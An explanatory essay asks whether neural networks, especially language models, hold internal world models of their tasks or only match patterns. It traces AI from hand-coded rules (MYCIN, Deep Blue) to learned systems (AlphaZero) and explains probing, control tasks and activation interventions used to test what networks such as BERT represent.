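# Whether deep learning systems represent the concepts of the tasks they solve or only match patterns

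## What would count as representing a task's concepts rather than matching patterns?

Deep learning programs learn a task by adjusting themselves to a large number of examples, rather than following rules written by engineers. They can write software, translate, play board games and hold conversations, but their success doesn't show how they do it. A program that plays legal chess may keep an internal record of where the pieces stand, in which case it represents part of what chess is about. Or it may have no such record and produce moves that resemble those in the games it trained on, which researchers call pattern matching. Nobody could tell which it was doing from its moves in familiar positions alone, but the difference can determine whether the program works in unfamiliar ones.

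### Networks, training and next-token prediction

A neural network turns one set of numbers into another through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. After training, the weights stay the same, but the units' results, called activations, change with the input. Any record of the particular board or sentence being processed would therefore be in the activations.

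Training sets the network's weights. For each example, an algorithm measures the loss, which is how far the network's output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After millions or billions of examples, the network does the task well. The procedure requires only that the weights reduce the loss, and nothing in it refers to the task's concepts.

Language models learn by predicting the next token. A token is usually a word or part of one, but it can also stand for a move in a game or a coordinate. The network receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). To write text, it adds a probable token to the sequence and repeats. Most of these models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. At every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each vector with a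 weighted mixture of information from other tokens. In "Anna put the cup down because it was hot", attention can carry information from "cup" to "it".

The goal a system was trained on does not fully describe what the system does. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet it produced eyes and memories. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model only predicts tokens, and therefore cannot reason or represent anything, because it was trained to predict them. This inference also ignores the later training of chatbots, in which engineers tune the network further on sample conversations and human ratings. Rejecting it removes one argument against internal representations but gives no reason to think that any particular network has them.

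### A scale from stored answers to planning

The most direct way to give right answers is to store them. Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up the conversation so far in a database of all possible exchanges and returning the stored reply. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argued that two systems could have the same actual and potential behaviour and yet only one be intelligent, because of how each processes information. Ben-Yami replied in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. Language models memorise some passages word for word, but they are not literal Blockheads. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they also produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

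Many cases fall between a database and a full model of a task, and a simple corridor illustrates them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use a line of up to five cells. An agent starts in cell 1 and can step left (L), step right (R) or stay, but L is illegal in the first cell and R is illegal in the last. The network is trained on strings of 100 random legal moves and is never given the agent's cell number.

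| Point on the scale | What the output rests on | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Stored table | An exact match with an example | Look up the moves so far and return the move that followed |
| Surface correlation | Something frequent in the data | Always answer "stay" |
| Bag of heuristics | Many local rules that vote on the output | "No R after four Rs", "no L after four Ls", and so on |
| Tracked state | A record of the facts that fix what can happen next | Add 1 for R, subtract 1 for L |
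| Coherent model | States whose relations match those of the whole task | Treat all histories that end in the same cell alike, on any question |
| Model for planning | A model that the system runs forward before it acts | Try out routes to cell 5 internally and take the shortest |

A heuristic is a local rule that gives the right answer in many cases but does not follow from the task's general rule. One example is the rule that R is illegal if the last four moves were all R, and legal otherwise. After R, R, R, R, the agent is in cell 5, and this heuristic and a position counter both correctly rule out R. A stored table does too, because about one training string in 54 begins this way and none of them continues with R. If the next move is "stay", the agent remains in cell 5 and the counter still holds 5. The table is right again, because about 900 of the 100,000 training strings begin with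 these five moves. But the last four moves are now R, R, R, stay, so the heuristic wrongly allows R. The heuristic and the counter agree on every shorter history.

The table cannot cover every legal history after twelve moves, because the corridor then allows 107,563 of them, more than there are training strings. Over the full 100 moves, there are more than 10⁴³ legal strings.

One can repair the heuristic by having it skip every "stay", but it then first fails after R, R, L, R, R, R. Further patches move the first error to longer histories, but no set of rules with a fixed look-back eliminates it. For example, twenty repetitions of "L, R" return an agent to cell 5 if it began there and to cell 4 if it began there, so the right answers differ even though the recent moves are identical. Yet a test on random strings would hardly expose even the crude first rule. That rule errs only in cell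 5, where the agent spends about 15% of a long string, so it is right at least 85% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues found that, in the five-cell corridor, their trained networks always ranked a legal move first. This is weak evidence that the networks track which cell they are in, because "stay" is legal in every cell and a network that always preferred it would do as well. They then trained the networks further on small datasets that attached an arbitrary label to each cell. A network with a coherent model should give the same label to every sequence of moves that ends in the same cell. The networks did this unreliably, and they tended to treat different cells alike when the same moves were legal in them.

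The top of the scale goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head can try out alternatives before acting (Quanta Magazine, *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*). The computer scientist Jacob Andreas orders models by the questions they can answer. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) illustrates his order with the solar system. A look-up table answers only the questions in it. A map shows which planet is nearest the sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, also shows where the planets will be relative to one another later. Only a simulator can help predict how the Earth's orbit would change if the sun were five percent heavier.

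### When an activation pattern represents something

A network's activations depend on its input, so they correlate with many things, but the network doesn't use most of these correlations. According to Millière and Buckner, naturalistic theories of representation in philosophy have converged on two conditions. Under the information condition, an internal state must reliably carry information about the feature it supposedly represents. Under the use condition, that information must guide what the system does next, so that changing the state changes the behaviour in a way that fits the state's content.

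Suppose that a small classifier, called a probe, can recover the agent's cell in the corridor from some pattern of activations. The pattern then carries the information. To show that the network uses it, a researcher would have to replace the pattern for cell 5 with the one for cell 4 and find that the network now gives R a substantial probability. The psychologist Gary Marcus drew a similar distinction in *muddles about models*, responding to Gurnee and Tegmark's claim to have extracted a map of the world from a language model. He objected that finding that something correlates with space does not make it a representation of space.

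A representation must also be able to be wrong. Philosophers illustrate the difficulty with a frog that has a neural state triggered by flies and occasionally by bees. One could say that the state means "fly or bee", but then it would never be mistaken. Most theories avoid this by appealing to function: the state is mistaken about the bee because evolution selected it for its role in catching flies. In a network, training can take the place of evolution. The requirement also suggests a test. Suppose the network wrongly allows R in cell 5, and a probe reads the pattern for cell 4 at that moment. If changing the pattern to the one for cell 5 fixes the error, the network had probably misrepresented the cell. If the pattern was already the one for cell 5, the error has another cause.

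A world model requires more than a single representation. Millière and Buckner define it minimally as a "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representation" of the entities, relations or processes in a system's environment. The relations among the internal states must mirror the relations among the things they represent. For example, the patterns for the five cells would form a sequence, and an R would shift the activations one place along it. Such correspondences are easy to find by accident, so the definition also requires the system's success to depend on the correspondence.

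They distinguish two stricter standards. One requires the model to be globally coherent, respecting all the constraints and equivalences of its domain. The other requires that the system can run the model offline to simulate futures and plan. They judge that a network trained on moves of the board game Othello appears to meet the minimal definition, while later analyses point to a bag of heuristics instead of one coherent procedure. Some theorists go further and reserve the word "representation" for offline use in planning and imagination, which would exclude the internal states of language models by definition.

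### What success and failure can show

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, how well a system does on a given test, from competence, the underlying capacity the test is meant to measure. Mitchell recalls a network that performed well without the underlying competence. It classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and it did well on photographs like those in its training set. Its developers then noticed that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because malignant lesions in their data were more often photographed beside one.

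Inferring from a failed test that a system lacks a capacity requires the same care, because a system can have the capacity and fail for unrelated reasons. For example, a person who knows which cell the agent is in can still press the wrong key. Millière and Buckner therefore recommend running controlled experiments with new material and examining the mechanism that produces the answer.

A careful sceptic claims that language models interpolate rather than copy, meaning that they succeed on cases close to their training examples and fail on cases with little or no support in the data. Small changes in the wording or structure of a problem can make performance collapse, which is evidence for this claim. But whether two cases are close depends on how similarity is measured. Two histories of fifty moves in the corridor can differ at nearly every step and end in the same cell. They are far apart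 for a system that compares moves but the same case for one that counts cells. Whether a success is interpolation therefore depends partly on what the system represents, which is the question at issue.

### Who holds which view

Sceptics make different arguments. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text lacks the connection between words and the world that meaning requires. Bender's phrase "stochastic parrots" has since become shorthand for rote repetition, but Millière and Buckner point out that this was not her main criticism.

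The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that language models succeed by approximately retrieving what they have stored. In 2025 he and his colleagues extended this criticism to models that write out reasoning steps before answering. They reported that whether the steps are valid can be unrelated to whether the answer is correct, and that models trained on invalid steps sometimes do better than models trained on valid ones. If so, the written steps are poor evidence that a model is following a procedure that fits the problem.

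Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, doubts language models but not neural networks. He wrote in 2022 that animals and humans learn models of how the world works, while machine-learning systems need a very large number of trials and are still less reliable. Quanta Magazine reports that by 2025 he believed a learned world model would require an entirely new, non-generative design. The cognitive scientist Tenenbaum (2026) similarly concludes that language alone is not enough to build a thinking machine.

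Marcus (2025) uses a different standard in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable record of some set of entities, like the board inside a chess program, and argues that nobody can point to such a record in a language model. His main evidence is that ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight but has made that kind of jump in play. He grants that the Othello result is the one solid case for a full model of even modest complexity. A record spread over thousands of activations would be hard to point to but could still meet the information and use conditions. The illegal moves are better evidence, but they count against a reliable model of the board and don't rule out one that works part of the time. His examples also come from models of 2025 and earlier.

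On the other side, Kenneth Li, Martin Wattenberg and their colleagues drew their conclusion from the Othello network, whose activations encode the state of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the experiment to larger language models and claims more direct evidence. Andrew Ng, a deep-learning researcher, called the Othello work compelling in 2023 and judged that language models understand the world to some extent. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues more generally that text is a projection of the world, so a network that predicts text accurately has to learn about that world. Quanta Magazine, which itself favors the bag-of-heuristics view, counts Sutskever and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among those who found it obvious that language models contain a small-scale model of reality.

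The dispute is partly about which standard to apply. The Othello experiments examine whether a model tracks state in one small, closed domain. Marcus and LeCun ask for something stable enough to reason with across an open domain. A reader can accept the Othello finding and still deny that a chatbot meets this standard, which is close to Marcus's position.

In May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed language researchers on whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined. Of the active researchers who took a side, 51% agreed. Agreement rose to 67% for models with access to images or other data besides text. It also varied by region, from 61% in the United States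 to 31% in Europe. The 327 respondents made up about 5% of those eligible, and Americans were overrepresented, so the exact split means little.

### Representation and understanding

Understanding may require more than a world model. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) takes its first case from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, a certain domino never falls. The only explanation available from a model that tracks every domino is that no neighbouring domino fell either, and so on back through the chain, whereas a person would want the explanation that 641 is prime.

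Gupta and Pruthi's second case is mathematical proof. Henri Poincaré observed that a person can check every step of a proof and still not see why the steps come in that order. The third case is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. A person can picture the jumps without knowing that Bohr introduced them to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. Following Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi hold that someone who doesn't know this does not understand the theory.

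They anticipate the reply that a richer world model could include "641 is prime" among its states. They answer that the notion of a world model would then fit any result, because a defender could add whatever a system failed to grasp as another state. This objection is fair against someone who adds states after the fact, but weaker against a specific claim about a specific network, because the information and use conditions apply to primality as they do to a board position. A researcher can look for a pattern of activations that separates primes from other numbers, alter it, and see whether the output changes accordingly.

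## How did AI stop building a task's concepts into its programs?

For roughly the first three decades of AI, programmers usually worked out which concepts a task required and wrote them into the program by hand. The concepts appeared by name in the code, so finding them required no experiments.

### Symbols and rules

Newell and Simon (1975) turned this practice into a theory in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains physical patterns (symbols), joins them into larger expressions, and has processes that create, change and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if it lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. They hypothesised that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that any large enough symbol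 system could be organised to be generally intelligent (sufficient), and that any generally intelligent system would prove, on analysis, to be a symbol system (necessary).

They presented this hypothesis as an empirical claim that might be false. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* describes a weak reading that counts the 0s and 1s of any digital computer as symbols. On that reading, the hypothesis claims only that intelligence can run on digital hardware, which is hard to test. The programs of the time reflected a stronger reading, in which symbols stand for things like chess pieces and diseases.

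MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised physicians on bacterial infections, was an expert system: it held specialists' knowledge as a list of rules. van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints one of them, which in shortened form is:

```
IF    GRAM  = GRAMNEG
AND   MORPH = ROD
AND   AIR   = ANAEROBIC
THEN  IDENTITY = BACTEROIDES  (0.6)
```

GRAM is the result of a staining test that divides bacteria into two groups, MORPH is the organism's shape, and AIR is whether it grows with or without oxygen. If all three conditions hold, the program concludes that the organism is *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. MYCIN had about 500 such rules. To identify an organism, it retrieved every rule about identity. If a condition was unknown, it tried the rules that could establish it, and if those failed, it prompted the physician for the answer. A physician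 who typed WHY saw the rule that the program was trying to apply. This explanation was accurate because the displayed rule was also the code that ran.

Yet a program can name a task's concepts without having a model of the task. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* points out that MYCIN's links between findings and diagnoses are condensed from models of disease that the rules leave out. The rule above, for example, does not explain why those three findings suggest *Bacteroides*. MYCIN was therefore closer to a bag of heuristics than a coherent model, even though every heuristic was written in medical terms. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had warned in 1976 that programmers fooled themselves by giving procedures names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested trying a meaningless name, such as G0034, to see whether the program still looked impressive.

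The rules also took a lot of work to write. Usually a medical expert stated a piece of knowledge in English and a programmer translated it into code. None of this work carried over to tasks outside medicine.

### Chess from Deep Blue to AlphaZero

Many researchers expected a program to need something like general intelligence to master chess. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In 1979 Hofstadter predicted that programs able to beat anyone at chess would also be generally intelligent.

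The machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 could only play chess. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes how the machine tried out moves, the replies to them and so on, at an average of 126 million positions per second in its longer searches. It then scored each final position and chose its move on the assumption that both sides would always pick their best continuation. The score came from an evaluation function, which added up values for about 8,000 features that the chips could detect, such as pinned pieces, trapped rooks and the safety of the king.

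One part of this function valued rooks by the file (column) they stood on. For each file, the chip established:

- whether an enemy pawn stood on it (2 cases)
- what blocked or guarded the way forward (4)
- whether the rook's own side had a pawn there (2)
- how many rooks were not stuck behind their own pawns (3)
- how close the file was to the centre (4)

This gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations, and a table held a value for each. The team also treated a pawn that might soon capture an enemy pawn as blocking a rook only about half as much. They report that this refinement was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. They created or tuned most of the features and values by hand, often after a grandmaster had exposed a weakness in a test game.

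Developers removed this kind of knowledge from chess programs in stages. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists programs that learned the values but kept hand-written features, and others that fed such features to a neural network. The paper's own program, AlphaZero, had even less of this knowledge built in.

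| Program | Features of a position | Values or weights | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Hand-written | Mostly set by hand | Hand-written |
| Meep (2009) | Hand-written | Learned from self-play | Hand-written |
| Giraffe (2015) | Partly hand-written, such as maps of attacked squares | Learned from self-play | Hand-written |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Learned from the piece positions and the rules | Learned from self-play | General-purpose, guided by the network |

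AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search then explores continuations, 800 for each move played during training. It favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good forecasts and have been tried few times. Each move's share of the tries becomes its probability in a second set, π, which is usually better than p because it comes from looking ahead.

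The program starts with random weights and plays both sides. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of the game. The first term penalises wrong forecasts. If the forecast was 0.2 and the player won, it is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, so that the next search begins with better guesses. The third, scaled by a constant c, keeps the weights small. Nothing in the formula refers to chess, and DeepMind used almost identical settings for Go and for shogi, the Japanese form of chess.

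AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. After nine hours and 44 million training games, it played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. It examined 80 thousand positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. It also beat the leading shogi program by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws.

One method had learned three games, but it needed a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. So mastering chess did not bring the learned program general intelligence either, contrary to what people had expected.

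### Speech, images and translation

In speech recognition, the change began in the 1970s, when systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical ones in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Neural networks replaced part of the statistical systems around 2011. That year, Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft used one to cut the share of wrong words in transcribed telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%.

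Many vision researchers changed their minds in 2012, after a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A network now known as AlexNet failed to include the right category among its five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs. The runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features, failed for 26.2%.

Machine translation moved from hand-written grammars to statistics in the 1990s and then to neural networks. When Google switched to neural networks in 2016, it reported about 60% fewer translation errors than with its statistical system on several major language pairs.

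### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), drew a general conclusion from such cases. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He based this on four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers often try to build their knowledge into their systems.
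2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton attributes the change to the falling cost of computation. Most researchers work as if the available computation were fixed, in which case adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. If a given budget buys twice as much computation every two years, the amount available grows less than threefold during a three-year project but about a thousandfold over twenty years. Methods that can use the extra computation then overtake those that cannot. Sutton acknowledges that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice, because researchers who spend time on one have less for the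 other, and built-in knowledge makes methods more complicated and harder to scale.

His cases are chess, Go, speech and vision. Chess supports him less clearly than he suggests. He describes Deep Blue's 1997 victory as a win for massive search over human understanding. Speed was an early aim. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, recalls wanting to see what would happen if an earlier machine ran a thousand times faster. But after losing to Kasparov in 1996, the Deep Blue team judged the search acceptable and spent most of its time on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. The team also more than doubled the number of chips, so we can't tell from the victory which change mattered more. AlphaZero supports him better, because it beat a program full of hand-written chess knowledge while examining far fewer positions.

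Sutton also concludes that researchers should stop building in simple ideas of space, objects, other agents or symmetry, and instead build methods that can discover such things. His advice is about what programmers write and does not imply that trained systems lack these concepts. If the advice works as he intends, the systems find them on their own.

### What success no longer reveals

Newell and Simon could say that programs were not black boxes, because a programmer could look inside and relate a program's structure to its behaviour. In Deep Blue, a programmer could find the table entry for a rook on an open file, raise it and predict which moves would score higher. Anyone with a trained network's file can likewise read every weight, but the weights have no labels, and a concept may be spread over thousands of them or be absent.

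AlphaZero's training loss is the same for chess and Go, so nobody can work out from it what either network learned about its game. Programmers did build some chess concepts into AlphaZero. Its input has a separate layer for each type of piece and others for castling rights, and its search uses the exact rules. They didn't build in king safety or open files, so researchers had to look for such concepts in the network after training.

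A program's success also used to be better evidence of which concepts it used. If programmers added a term for king safety to a hand-written chess program and it then played better, they knew that the term was useful and that the program used it. When a neural network plays better after more training, the improvement shows only that its new weights are better for the task. Those weights might encode a general concept of king safety, many local rules about pawns near the king, or something players have no word for.

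### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988, during an earlier revival of neural networks called connectionism, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that such networks could not be an alternative to symbols. They began with the fact that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. A person who had only memorised a phrase book would lack it, because one can learn any entry without learning the others.

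Their explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. If a network instead had one unit for "John as the lover" and another for "John as the beloved", nothing would connect the two, so the network could have the first thought and be incapable of the second. *Systematicity redux* restates the resulting dilemma. A network without structured representations cannot explain systematicity, while one that explains it by having them merely implements a symbol system, as transistors implement a word processor, and so is not a rival theory of the mind.

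One reply was that the first half of the dilemma misdescribes neural networks. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed to numerous attempts to give networks structured representations, and concluded that such representations could not be the main disagreement between the two sides.

Other researchers tried to show that a network could handle sentence structure without merely implementing a symbol system. Paul Smolensky and Jordan Pollack found ways to encode a sentence's structure in a single vector. David Chalmers then trained a network to turn vectors for active sentences into vectors for their passive forms without first unpacking them into words. A symbol system would have to take the sentence apart, so this looked like a different kind of processing. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reviewed these and similar models and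 concluded that it was generally unclear whether they met this challenge.

A network that implemented a symbol system for chess would represent chess, so the second half of the dilemma doesn't count against the view that networks represent their tasks. The first half still matters, because a network's design allows systematicity but doesn't guarantee it. Researchers have to test case by case whether training produces it, which they do with experiments on recombining known parts.

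### How far the lesson holds

In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) asks for which problems general methods keep winning, and he thinks a great deal depends on the answer. AlphaZero worked under unusually good conditions, because the rules of chess let it generate 44 million games without a human opponent and each game ended in a clear result. MYCIN's task lacks these conditions, since nobody can let millions of infections run their course to see which drug works.

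A more basic objection is that human knowledge moved into the data, the rewards and the design of the network. People labelled the photographs that AlexNet learned from, and they wrote the text that language models learn to predict. Sutton himself notes that vision networks keep convolution, a design that looks for the same pattern everywhere in an image. In 2020 the developers of the chess engine Stockfish added a small neural network that scores positions, and trained it on millions of positions that the engine's own searches had evaluated. Knowledge that programmers had once written as rules thus became training data. A 2024 release removed the hand-written evaluation entirely but kept the search, with its many rules specific to chess. The strongest engines therefore don't follow AlphaZero's method in full, although their success confirms that learned evaluation beats hand-written evaluation.

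AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, had more built-in science than its successor when it won the field's blind test in 2020. It compared related proteins, because parts that change together in evolution often touch. Its layers also updated distances in groups of three, because the sides of a triangle constrain one another. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, kept the triangle updates but dropped much of the other special machinery for geometry and relied less on evolutionary comparison, yet it could also predict how proteins bind to DNA and to drug-like molecules. AlphaFold had moved in the direction Sutton predicted, but built-in knowledge had produced the first breakthrough and some of it remained useful.

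Marcus and others conclude that the best systems will be neuro-symbolic, combining networks with explicit symbols. AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind presented in 2024, is an example. A language model suggested extra points and lines to draw, a hand-written engine derived what followed from them, and together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. But in July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad while reasoning entirely in ordinary language, so a symbolic engine was evidently not necessary at that level. Exact tools still help in practice, and Marcus counts a language model that runs computer code as a neuro-symbolic system.

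Sutton doubts language models for the opposite reason. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use enormous amounts of computation but are also a way of putting in human knowledge, so whether they follow his lesson is an open question. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In his view, language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and so have no real model of the world. But inferring this from the training goal alone is an example of the redescription fallacy.

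## How do researchers test what a trained network represents?

A language model that reads "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", because the subject, "keys", is plural. But the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular and can lead the model to choose "is". Linguists call such a noun an attractor. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) uses 1,200 prompts of this kind, which combine nouns such as "key" and "child" with attractors of the opposite number. A model that reliably prefers the right verb on these prompts is not simply copying the number of the nearest noun. It may represent the subject as singular or plural, or it may follow another rule that gives the same answers. Researchers look inside the network to find out which.

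### Probing

Researchers usually start by training a probe, a classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, from the network's internal vectors. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a next-token model predicts the verb from its vector for the last word, "cabinet", so a researcher might probe that vector halfway through the network. Since "cabinet" is singular, if the probe predicts a plural subject, that information must come from elsewhere in the sentence.

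A linear probe computes softmax(Wx), where x is the activation vector and W is a grid of weights with one row for "plural" and one for "singular". Multiplying x by each row gives two scores, s₁ for plural and s₂ for singular, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

P(plural) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but a made-up vector with two can show the calculation. Suppose x is (2, 1) and the rows of W are (1, 0.5) for plural and (−1, 0.5) for singular. The scores are then 2.5 and −1.5, so the probe gives "plural" a probability of 98%. To find W, the researcher trains the probe on sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, leaving the language model unchanged. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

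A probe can score well even if the network never computed whether the subject is singular or plural. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. The probe might detect traces of the word "keys" in the activations and have memorised that "keys" is plural.

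One check is to train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing but still passes on information about its input. Hewitt and Liang's check is a control task. The researcher gives every noun a random label, so that "keys" might always count as singular and "child" as plural, and trains a probe to predict these labels. A network has no reason to represent them, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. The numbers in this table are invented:

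| Probe | Real labels | Real labels, untrained network | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 96% | 70% | 68% | 28 |
| Flexible | 97% | 91% | 93% | 4 |

The flexible probe's 97% is weak evidence about what the trained network represents, because the probe does almost as well on an untrained network. The linear probe's 96% is much better evidence.

Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern when they probed ELMo, a language network from 2018, for parts of speech. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with one extra layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was only 4.5 points. Shrinking that layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 points and barely affected the accuracy on real labels.

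Low selectivity can come from the activations rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations cannot help a probe learn random labels, after a probe that had looked highly selective on other tests scored 74% on them. If a vector clearly identifies its word, even a simple probe can learn an arbitrary label for each word. The random labels must also be chosen to test for the shortcut that the researcher is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have succeeded by detecting how early in a model's written reasoning an activation occurred. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same position, and all 50 of the paper's main probes beat this control.

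Even a selective probe may find information that the network doesn't use. BERT, a transformer from 2018, fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover whether a noun was singular or plural almost perfectly at every layer of BERT. But after the last layer, BERT fills the blank using only the vector at the blank, so the information still in the noun's vector can no longer affect the verb.

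### Changing the activations

To test whether a network uses the information, researchers change the activations and predict what will happen to the output. Lasri and colleagues erased number from BERT's activations. They trained a linear probe, took the direction θ along which it separated singular from plural, and removed that direction from each vector by multiplying it by

P = I − θθᵀ / ‖θ‖²

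where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. In the invented example, this turns (2, 1) into (0, 1), and the probe's answer falls to 50%. They then trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the procedure until no linear probe could recover the number. Erasing it impaired BERT's choice of verbs, so BERT had been using it. They also found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs, and that the information passes from one to the other between the third and eighth layers, mostly by way of other words.

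Any damage to a network can make it worse, so reversing the feature is a stricter test than erasing it. If the pattern means "plural", its opposite should make the model choose "is". Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found a set of directions b₁, …, bₖ that together encode number in BERT. They wrote λⱼ for a vector's position along each direction and replaced the vector h with

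h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ)

Setting α = 1 erases the grammatical number, and setting α = 2 produces the mirror image. In the example, α = 2 turns (2, 1) into (−2, 1), which the probe classifies as singular with 98% confidence. If this change only removed the information, the network would choose the right verb about half the time, but if it made the network treat plural subjects as singular and vice versa, accuracy would approach zero.

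Hao and Linzen altered every word's vector at BERT's eighth layer. BERT chose the right verb in 91.7% of sentences before the change and the wrong verb in 84.6% after it. Altering only the subject's vector at that layer reduced accuracy to 57.5%, because by then BERT had often spread the information about whether the subject was singular or plural across several words' vectors. This happened in sentences with a second clue, such as "The author that admires the teachers is happy", where "admires" also shows that the author is singular. Without such a clue, altering the subject's vector in the early layers was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

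They also checked for side effects by moving the vectors of words other than nouns and verbs. Moving these vectors along the number directions did not make BERT worse at predicting the words, but moving them along eight random directions made its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, about 53 times higher. The number directions therefore seem to encode little besides number. However, the strongest results came from α = 5, which moves a vector to the opposite side and four times as far out as it was originally. The network may rarely or never produce such activations by itself.

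Patching avoids this problem by using only activations that the network has produced. The researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet", stores the vector for "key" at some layer, and puts it in place of the vector for "keys" when the model runs on "The keys to the cabinet". The sentences differ only in the number of the subject, so if the model's prediction switches from "are" to "is", the switch must come from that difference. Repeating this for each layer and word shows where the network keeps the subject's number.

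Researchers can also block connections within a network. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer that chose the right verb in over 99% of template sentences, with up to three attractors. In three of four training runs, blocking the single attention link from subject to verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to about 50%. In those runs, the network depended on that link to get the subject's grammatical number.

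### When the network gets the verb wrong

The corridor test for misrepresentation also works for grammar. If a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" because it has misrepresented the subject, the probe should classify the subject as singular, and changing the activation to represent a plural subject should change the verb to "are".

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, ran this test on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running memory. Their probes read the number correctly from the second layer's memory 91% of the time when the network went on to choose the right verb, and 65% of the time when it chose the wrong one. In sentences with an attractor that the network got wrong, the probes' readings after the attractor were wrong more often than right. The readings were already less accurate than in sentences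 the network got right when it reached the subject, before the attractor appeared.

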